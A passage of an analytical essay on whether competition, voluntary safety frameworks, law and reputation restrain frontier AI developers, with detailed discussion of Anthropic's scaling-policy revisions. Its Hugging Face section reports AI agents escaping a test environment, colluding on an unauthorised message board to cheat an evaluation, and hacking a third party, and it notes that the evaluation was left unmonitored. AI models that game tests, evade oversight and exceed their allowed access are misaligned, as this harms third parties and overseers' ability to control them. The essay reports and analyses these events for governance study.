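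As with Tan's saviour premium, the excuse can even justify going ahead, but only if the developer's model takes the place of a more dangerous one. Suppose a developer's new model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and if the developer holds back, there is a 70% chance that a rival will release a model with a 2% risk. Holding back then leaves a 1.4% risk, so going ahead is safer if it keeps the rival from releasing anything. If the rival is just as likely to release its model either way, the total risk is about 2.4% with the developer's model and 1.4% without it. AI companies usually release competing models instead of leaving the market to whoever comes first.

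Replacement can also take time. Dewatripont and Tirole point out that when suppliers compete by choosing how much capacity to build, one supplier's better conduct doesn't lead its rivals to produce more. A developer short of chips couldn't immediately serve all the customers a more careful competitor turned away, but it could still train a dangerous model with the chips it had. A shortage therefore weakens the excuse for selling a product more than the excuse for building one.

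The excuse is persuasive even when acting on it leads to a bad result for everyone. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, a person deciding alone could either take €10 or save a mouse's life. In another version, the mouse had a chance only if all eight members of a group gave up the money, and many more people took the money. Each could reasonably say that giving it up would probably achieve nothing. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the excuse, because nobody could take the place of a developer that held back.

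A careful developer can also make a longer-term argument, based on market selection, that holding back now would leave less careful companies leading the industry in five years. This is true in the growth example, where caution lowers the careful lab's share by 17 percentage points. But the same reasoning could justify giving up nearly all of that caution. A lab that uses 25% of its computing power for safety could cut this to 6% and still claim to be better than a rival that uses 5%.

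### Whether Anthropic's success refutes the claim

Selection should be weakest where firms have money to spare. In Alchian's account, firms need only positive profits to survive, and Shleifer notes that Nike could afford to respond to protests about child labour because its brand earned it more than an ordinary shoemaker earns. Selection also weakens if a few people who care about safety control the company, as Anthropic's founders largely do, or if customers will pay for reliability. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows that even markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising. A developer that specialised in dependable AI for businesses might escape some of the pressure to match a careless rival.

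Anthropic has had several of these advantages. It set out to be the cautious developer, and its quarterly revenue still grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, to about $17 billion. This is strong evidence that a company with a reputation for caution can lead the industry, but much weaker evidence that caution brings no competitive disadvantage. The less careful lab in the growth example gained only 15% a year on its rival, and a disadvantage of that size would be almost impossible to notice in a company growing as fast as Anthropic. 凤凰网 credits this growth to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The tool's buyers have good reason to pay for reliability but much less reason to pay for protection against an engineered pandemic.

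One success could also be partly luck. Alchian warned that nobody can judge how much luck contributed to a company's long survival without knowing how many companies started out. For AI, that count would have to include cautious groups that never grew and those that refused to train frontier models at all, neither of which would appear on a list of leading developers.

Anthropic may also have become less cautious as it grew. Its safety policy has changed, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that apart from embedding outside evaluators, the company won't slow down on its own. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Market selection could explain this, because investors and customers might have rewarded the parts of Anthropic's caution that helped the business while making the rest harder to keep. Or Anthropic's leaders may simply have changed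 their minds about what one company can achieve alone.

The November delay counts somewhat against this criticism. Anthropic held back its own training and reassigned staff without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But it was financially comfortable, with $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count and a valuation well over a trillion dollars. Delaying would be harder if Anthropic had fallen behind a rival, because a six-week delay might then drive away the customers and investors it needed to catch up.

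## What has become of voluntary safety commitments

Developers have put many of their safety promises in writing since 2023, so outsiders can check whether developers kept them when doing so became expensive. The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

### How a safety framework works

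In a safety framework, a developer promises to respond if a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The developer tests for that capability, perhaps by comparing how well novices plan the work with and without the model. The promised response might be filters that block dangerous questions or tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

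The promise is hardest to keep when the safeguards aren't ready. Suppose a new model will be finished in four months, but its safeguards will take seven. A developer with a strict framework would hold the model back for three months. In Gan's baseline, a racing lab would refuse even one month of delay unless the delay cut the hazard by about 8%. A framework is therefore best judged by what the developer has promised to do during those three months.

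### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights and publish safety evaluations. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

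In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

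| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Their best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

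A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which could be because a company kept its security arrangements secret. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company might have tested its models without them.

All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public safety information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if companies mostly keep the promises that also help them sell their products.

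### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks they produced

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies signed later.

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published frameworks, though xAI met the deadline only with a draft. The other eight, including Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, broke their promise to publish one, which is about the easiest kind of promise to verify.

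Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing, and it was often unclear who would decide. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

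Stelling and colleagues found that a company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one competitor had already committed to each of those practices, so they can't all have been impractical. This result doesn't depend on holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, which they acknowledge may be unfair. However, they scored companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and a careful company could have a vague policy.

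Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a score of 83%, which doesn't conflict with these low marks. Their study awarded a full point for any adequate public evidence on a loosely worded promise, while SaferAI assessed whether the promise was specific enough to hold a company to it.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, grades companies on their wider conduct as well as their frameworks. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. No company scored above a D on its plans for preventing an existential catastrophe.

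### Late reports, and a clause about rivals

By the spring of 2025, some developers were releasing models before publishing the safety reports that were supposed to accompany them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first, rather thin report on it about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, but anyone could use the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework, and in July released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a report. It published both documents in August.

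A late report means that nobody outside the company could check the results before the public had the model, but it doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests.

In April 2025 OpenAI also revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall chance of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

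These conditions prevent a company from quietly abandoning its safeguards, but they tie its standards to those of the least careful developer. If every company adopted the clause, all of them could lower their safeguards to just above the worst developer's. The condition about overall harm may not prevent this, because a second dangerous model adds less danger when one is already on the market. OpenAI would be relying on much the same excuse that Dewatripont and Tirole describe, that somebody else is doing the harm anyway.

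### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, from ASL-2 for the models of the time to stricter levels for more dangerous ones. If a model was about to need safeguards that Anthropic couldn't yet provide, the company would pause development and deployment until it could.

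Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and says it did so at reasonable cost. It put the filters in place with the other ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company reasoned that criminals seeking help with chemical or biological weapons were more likely to trick the public model than to steal it.

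In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. These were small failings, and few companies would have volunteered them. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic's promise to pause was never as firm as it looked, because a footnote allowed for exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the footnote widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was merely about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Six months later, OpenAI adopted its own clause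 about rivals, which drew much more attention.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's next threshold for AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. But the company said that ruling out the threshold was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

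Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer includes the general promise to pause. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 safeguards are in the first group, while protection against theft by well-resourced states, which would be much harder to achieve, moved to the second. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

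In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more openness. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

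### The clauses about competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will still hold back. Much of it concerns "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
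| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed those rivals' safety, and to delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless | No specific promise to delay |

Critics of private stewardship worry most about the situation in the last row, where Anthropic has promised least. That situation may also be the most common. If Anthropic has four close rivals, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that its models are safe, the chance that all four can is only 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that all four can, which is hard to get while developers keep their best models secret.

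When every team's capability is public in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. The first promise closely resembles that behavior. Anthropic would presumably keep its basic safeguards, but the extra delay would last only as long as its lead.

The second promise is more hopeful. Like the strategy of the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can make a slower pace stable once developers have adopted it. But if every developer waited for proof that the others were being careful, none would have to slow down first.

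Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to favor it. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or use a footnote to avoid. Their main worry had been that without the promise, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have credibly shown the world that the danger was serious, whereas a company that publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and then releases the model would alarm people far less. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports.

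The two analysts may be right about what Anthropic would have done, but their defence concedes a lot to the case against private firms. The promise to pause was the part of the policy designed for when safety and commercial interest conflicted, and the analysts, though fairly sympathetic, didn't expect the company to keep it.

### What has happened under the new policy

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April 2026 it added that it could still pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In version 3.4, from July and still listed as current on December 2, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when no clause requires it. The company also delayed a new frontier model by six weeks, as reported in CyberScoop's *Anthropic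 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), which shows that it can slow down without a binding promise.

The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define.

| Version | When a model would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | It could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, with a higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research |
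| 3.0 (February 2026) | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As before, but measured by progress in AI capabilities and not by researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

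"Doubling" means two years' progress in one. If better methods and more computing power normally made AI training nine times as effective each year, the threshold would require an 81-fold gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, also excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down by as much. For example, if automation doubled the pace and a chip shortage halved it, progress would not count as doubled. Anthropic reasons that progress would not then be self-reinforcing. But the company would still rely heavily on AI systems for its research, and a separate threshold for misaligned systems would have to cover that danger.

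On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met this threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A safety report dated the day before found that the latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company called this assessment uncertain.

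METR, an outside testing organisation, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, though it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. It published these findings in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after seeing a private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact confidential material from the review, and METR could say whether it had done so. Few developers have given an outsider this much access and let it disagree in public.

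Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports. It doesn't commit the company to stop if it can't make a strong argument that its models are safe, which the policy now recommends for the whole industry instead. The clauses about competitors could also apply, since the threshold is meant to match the policy's definition of a highly capable model.

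Anthropic has met some of the non-binding goals it set itself, though it mostly judges its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined. So a public target can help, at least when reaching it doesn't require holding back a product.

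### The White House accord of 2026

The accord of September 29, 2026 is the newest voluntary commitment and in some ways the most specific. Five frontier developers and Nvidia signed it after three of the companies disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

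The accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which didn't require a board committee or an auditor of the controls as a whole. It also addresses a weakness in most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored, which had little independent oversight. But it creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments let the public verify compliance, but the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own directors, which doesn't make that possible.

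The signatories disagree about how much more is needed. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord's text does not rule out future laws. Gan's model suggests that audits without a speed limit may not slow the race.

An auditor would also need commitments specific enough to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that compliance with a framework's commitments can be hard to measure and open to interpretation. Checking whether a company kept risk "acceptable" is much harder than checking whether it ran a test on time. Anthropic already commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the results were safe.

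### Why the promises weakened

Anthropic gives three reasons for dropping its old policy: its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, governments were slow to act, and it might be unable to provide some safeguards alone.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions about a pathogen is different from making one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, the company also has more powerful models.

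Ambiguity also lets a company reach the answer it prefers. Suppose its staff think there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means installing a $50 million filter, they will probably say that it has. If it means a pause that costs $5 billion, somebody is bound to make a good case that it hasn't. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw this as a flaw in its old policy, which gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold with burdensome requirements. Less than nine months after it eased the requirements for crossing the research threshold, Anthropic announced that it had crossed it. Its models had also improved a great deal by then, so the timing only suggests that the change influenced the announcement.

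Poor measurement can't explain the whole change. A company that only distrusted its tests could have kept the promise to pause and applied it whenever it was unsure. Anthropic took this cautious approach with ASL-3, where the safeguards were affordable, but it dropped the obligation to act alone when they were very expensive or impossible. It cites a RAND study which found that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible", but a promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready is meant for that case.

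Competition explains this part of the change better. Version 3.0 warns that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI's clause is also about rivals, and SaferAI found that several companies measured their risk against their competitors'. Yet Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Like firms in the race models, it weakened its promise because of what rivals might do, not because a particular rival had forced it to.

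A law that made every developer pause at the same threshold would remove most of the competitive reason not to pause. But regulators would face the same ambiguous tests as developers and could set the threshold in the wrong place. A common rule would help most with safeguards that are clearly useful but would put a company at too great a disadvantage if it adopted them alone.

Anthropic's leaders could also have been wrong in 2023 about what a useful policy looked like, and a company should be able to correct a mistake. This explanation is less convincing because Anthropic relaxed the obligation that would have burdened it most, even though outside review is stronger than it was and the safeguards already in place stayed. SaferAI also found that other companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

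### From promises to law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that frameworks changed the whole industry even if individual promises weakened. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies copied Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. Eleven other companies now have frameworks. Amodei counts such imitation as part of the "race to the top".

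Companies do seem to copy one another, but governments deserve some of the credit because most of those eleven published their frameworks around the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. They also copied the format more readily than the substance, judging by SaferAI's median score of 18%.

The voluntary commitments' more important achievement may be that they gave legislators something to work from. California, New York and the European Union have all built laws around safety frameworks, and those laws would probably have been harder to pass if the industry could have called the idea unworkable.

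California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. They must publish a safety report by the time they release a new model, so a delay like xAI's with Grok 4 would now be illegal there. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

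The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues note that companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

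The American laws mostly hold companies to promises that they write themselves. SB 53 doesn't set a threshold or require anyone to pause. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic voluntarily went beyond these requirements when it dropped its promise to pause, and the law would not have stopped it. The company now uses a separate framework to meet its legal obligations, so the Responsible Scaling Policy isn't its main compliance document.

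Enforcing a company's written commitments also gives its lawyers a reason to word them more vaguely. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement didn't apply to this model. Stelling and colleagues had already observed that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

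The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules could still hurt it in court or with customers, and the EU's fines could run into billions of dollars. But Congress may pass the draft Great American AI Act, which would suspend the state requirements before anyone has tested them properly. Under that law, developers would again write their own safety plans, though outside auditors would check them.

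## Reputation as a restraint

A developer that earns back a $1 million fine in minutes might still obey the law if breaking it drove customers away. Many defenders of private firms trust reputation more than courts, with some reason, since it keeps sellers honest in many markets with little help from the law. Whether it can also restrain firms from taking catastrophic risks with AI depends on who notices the danger and what they can do about it.

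### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market with no courts or warranties, where managers care only about money and a firm can secretly make a shoddy product and charge the price of a good one. Buyers can't judge quality until after they buy, but then they tell everyone else. A firm that cheats therefore makes extra profit for one period and loses all future sales of the good product.

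Let *H* be the firm's yearly profit from honest production, *C* its one-time profit from cheating, and *r* the rate at which it discounts future profits. Honest production is worth *H/r*, and cheating is worth *C/(1 + r)*. The firm stays honest if

*C/H < (1 + r)/r*.

At a discount rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so the firm resists any temptation worth less than 21 times its yearly honest profit.

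If competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, the business the firm would lose by cheating earns no profit, so *H* is zero and the firm always cheats, even though every customer will find out. Klein and Leffler conclude that reputation works only if customers pay more than the product costs to make. That cost excludes money the firm could not recover by closing down. A developer that lost its customers could never recover what it had spent on advertising, but it could rent its chips to somebody else, so the chips give it little reason to protect its name.

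A price war between developers would therefore weaken reputation as a restraint. For now, though, this part of the theory supports the firms' defenders. Investors value the leading developers at over $1 trillion, which makes sense only if they expect large profits later, and a company with that much future business has good reason to protect it.

### Applying the conditions to catastrophic risk

The result also requires that buyers notice poor quality, know which firm supplied it and can take their business elsewhere, and that the firm expects to survive long enough for the lost sales to hurt it. Ordinary chatbot errors meet these conditions fairly well, because a business that gets wrong answers knows which firm's model gave them.

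Customers are much less likely to notice that a developer has skipped its tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer's future profits are worth $100 billion and the tests cost $2 billion. If customers would notice the missing tests and leave, the developer runs them. But suppose customers would find out only from an accident that the tests would have prevented, and the chance of this accident is 1%. The developer then skips the tests, because doing so loses it $1 billion in expected profits but saves it $2 billion.

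Customers, like victims in court, may not know whose model to blame even after an accident. Klein and Leffler mention in a footnote that when buyers can't tell firms apart, one firm's bad product drives customers away from the whole industry, so that firm bears only part of the loss and quality falls.

A business can easily leave an AI developer if it already uses two suppliers, but not if it has built its software around a single model. The bigger problem is that most victims of a pandemic or a large cyberattack would not be the developer's customers, so they could not punish it by leaving. Customers could do so on their behalf, but they would have to give up a product that still works for them.

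A firm that may not survive has less future business to protect. If a start-up has a 30% chance each year of failing for some other reason, its effective discount rate rises from 5% to 50%, and the cutoff falls from 21 years' profit to 3. It will cheat for any gain above that. Ohlrogge found the same pressure in polluting firms approaching bankruptcy.

Reputation also adds no deterrent beyond liability in the largest disasters. The hypothetical $1 trillion developer's value comes mostly from future sales. If a $20 trillion judgment would wipe out that value, the owners would lose nothing more when customers left. Fear for its reputation can make a firm more careful about accidents that it would survive or for which it would not be held liable.

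### Which harms the market punishes

Economists measure reputational losses with event studies. They compare a company's share price just after bad news with the price predicted from the rest of the market's movement, then subtract the fines, damages and repairs that investors should expect. The remainder is roughly the value of the lost business. If news of a scandal takes $200 million off a company's value and the fines and clean-up will cost $190 million, the reputational loss is about $10 million.

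Product recalls usually involve a danger to customers. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders of drug and car makers lost substantially more than the direct costs of a recall, such as repairing or destroying the defective goods. Competitors' shareholders lost money too. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined these findings and found much weaker evidence for cars.

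Air crashes kill customers in public view, so they should be close to a best case for reputation as a restraint. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied 74 accidents between 1960 and 1985 and found that the airline lost about 1% of its share value on average, much less than the accident cost society. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that investors marked down airlines that were at fault but not those that were unlucky. Part of the loss came from higher insurance premiums. Investors therefore penalize carelessness, but only modestly, even when the victims are the airline's own passengers.

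Pollution mostly harms people with no connection to the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost a statistically significant amount of share value when news of a violation broke, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties, with no sign of a separate reputational penalty. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, replicated this result, and with more recent data found smaller falls in share value and again no significant reputational penalty on average.

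These industries differ in many ways besides who gets hurt. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) offers a cleaner comparison because it covers only British financial firms. Firms penalised by regulators for wronging customers or investors suffered reputational losses nearly nine times as large as the fines, but the study detected no such losses for firms penalised for wronging third parties.

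The most likely explanation is that customers act in their own interest. People expect a broker who cheated them to do it again, but petrol from a refinery that poisons a river works as well as any other. The studies cover only violations that came to light at companies with traded shares, and none of the violations came close to a catastrophe. A disaster that killed a million strangers might disgust customers in a way that an illegal discharge doesn't. But that disgust would restrain a developer only if the developer expected it beforehand and gave it weight even though the chance of disaster was small.

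With AI, harm to strangers can matter to customers too. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers might also disobey the business paying for it, so customers can learn something about the product from an attack on a third party. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's customers had a chance to act on such information.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would improve their scores. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model that it used only internally, and says that GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

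Hugging Face called the police and then announced the attack on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. No law required OpenAI to disclose this, as Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. California and New York require developers to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion in property.

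OpenAI gave outsiders access to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, note its findings that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test and that around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had missed several chances to catch them. One of its teams had seen an agent using the board in late May, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company let the evaluation continue.

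OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. An employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents doing internal work on Codex, its coding platform, but that it didn't by default monitor the separate system where it evaluates models. OpenAI had a technical reason to remove some safeguards from a test of dangerous abilities, but not to leave the test unmonitored. One would expect this difference in safeguards from a company that is most careful where its customers would notice.

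### What it cost OpenAI

The incident had little visible effect on sales. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a report that OpenAI ended the third quarter with annualised revenue of $50 billion, 77% more than a year before. Sales to businesses, which have the most to fear from a disobedient agent, had more than doubled. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said growth had picked up after the June launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

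Sales might have grown faster without the incident. But if many customers had left for OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, its growth should have accelerated that quarter, and instead it slowed sharply. Businesses may have decided that the fault lay in OpenAI's tests, not in the product they were buying. They may also have doubted that anyone else was safer. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Mythos gained unauthorised access during internal use, which a researcher discovered when the model sent them an email.

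The effect on OpenAI's valuation is harder to judge. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the November valuation was 11% below the $1.4 trillion the company had first sought. OpenAI had also cut its fundraising target by $10 billion to about $20 billion, which *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) connects to a general sell-off in AI shares. Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion in its public offering, but Deutscher relays a report that several of its investors thought this unrealistic and that one suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion. Market sentiment could therefore explain OpenAI's entire shortfall. A loss as large as the average one after an air crash would be only about $12 billion, too small to detect in a negotiation over hundreds of billions.

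Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27 (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). The computing power would have cost OpenAI about 18 hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

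Governments reacted more strongly than customers. Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records of the breach. In September, senators from both parties demanded information, though ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have tended to fail in Congress. A private lawsuit later that month sought a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the suit meritless.

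California sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then obstructed the attorney general's investigation. The state wants a court to order changes in how the company operates. No court has ruled on these claims. So far, though, OpenAI's experience looks much like that of the polluters, in that the law is the main threat and customers have mostly not reacted.

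The company did change some of its practices. OpenAI's plan of action includes tighter security for its research network, better monitoring of agents and of models' written reasoning, and a single process for responding to incidents. It also reviewed what its models had done in other tests. By late September it had notified "dozens of third parties" that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026). Yet that autumn it had to pause training again because agents had escaped another secure environment. OpenAI seems to have become more willing to stop, but its new controls apparently weren't yet good enough.

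OpenAI's disclosure in July is probably the best evidence that it cares about its reputation, since no law required it to come forward. But Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and gone to the police, and being caught would have looked worse than confessing. A company that worries about its reputation also has a reason to keep quiet about incidents that nobody else has noticed. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI disclosed this attack but kept quiet about other incidents.

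### How its rivals responded

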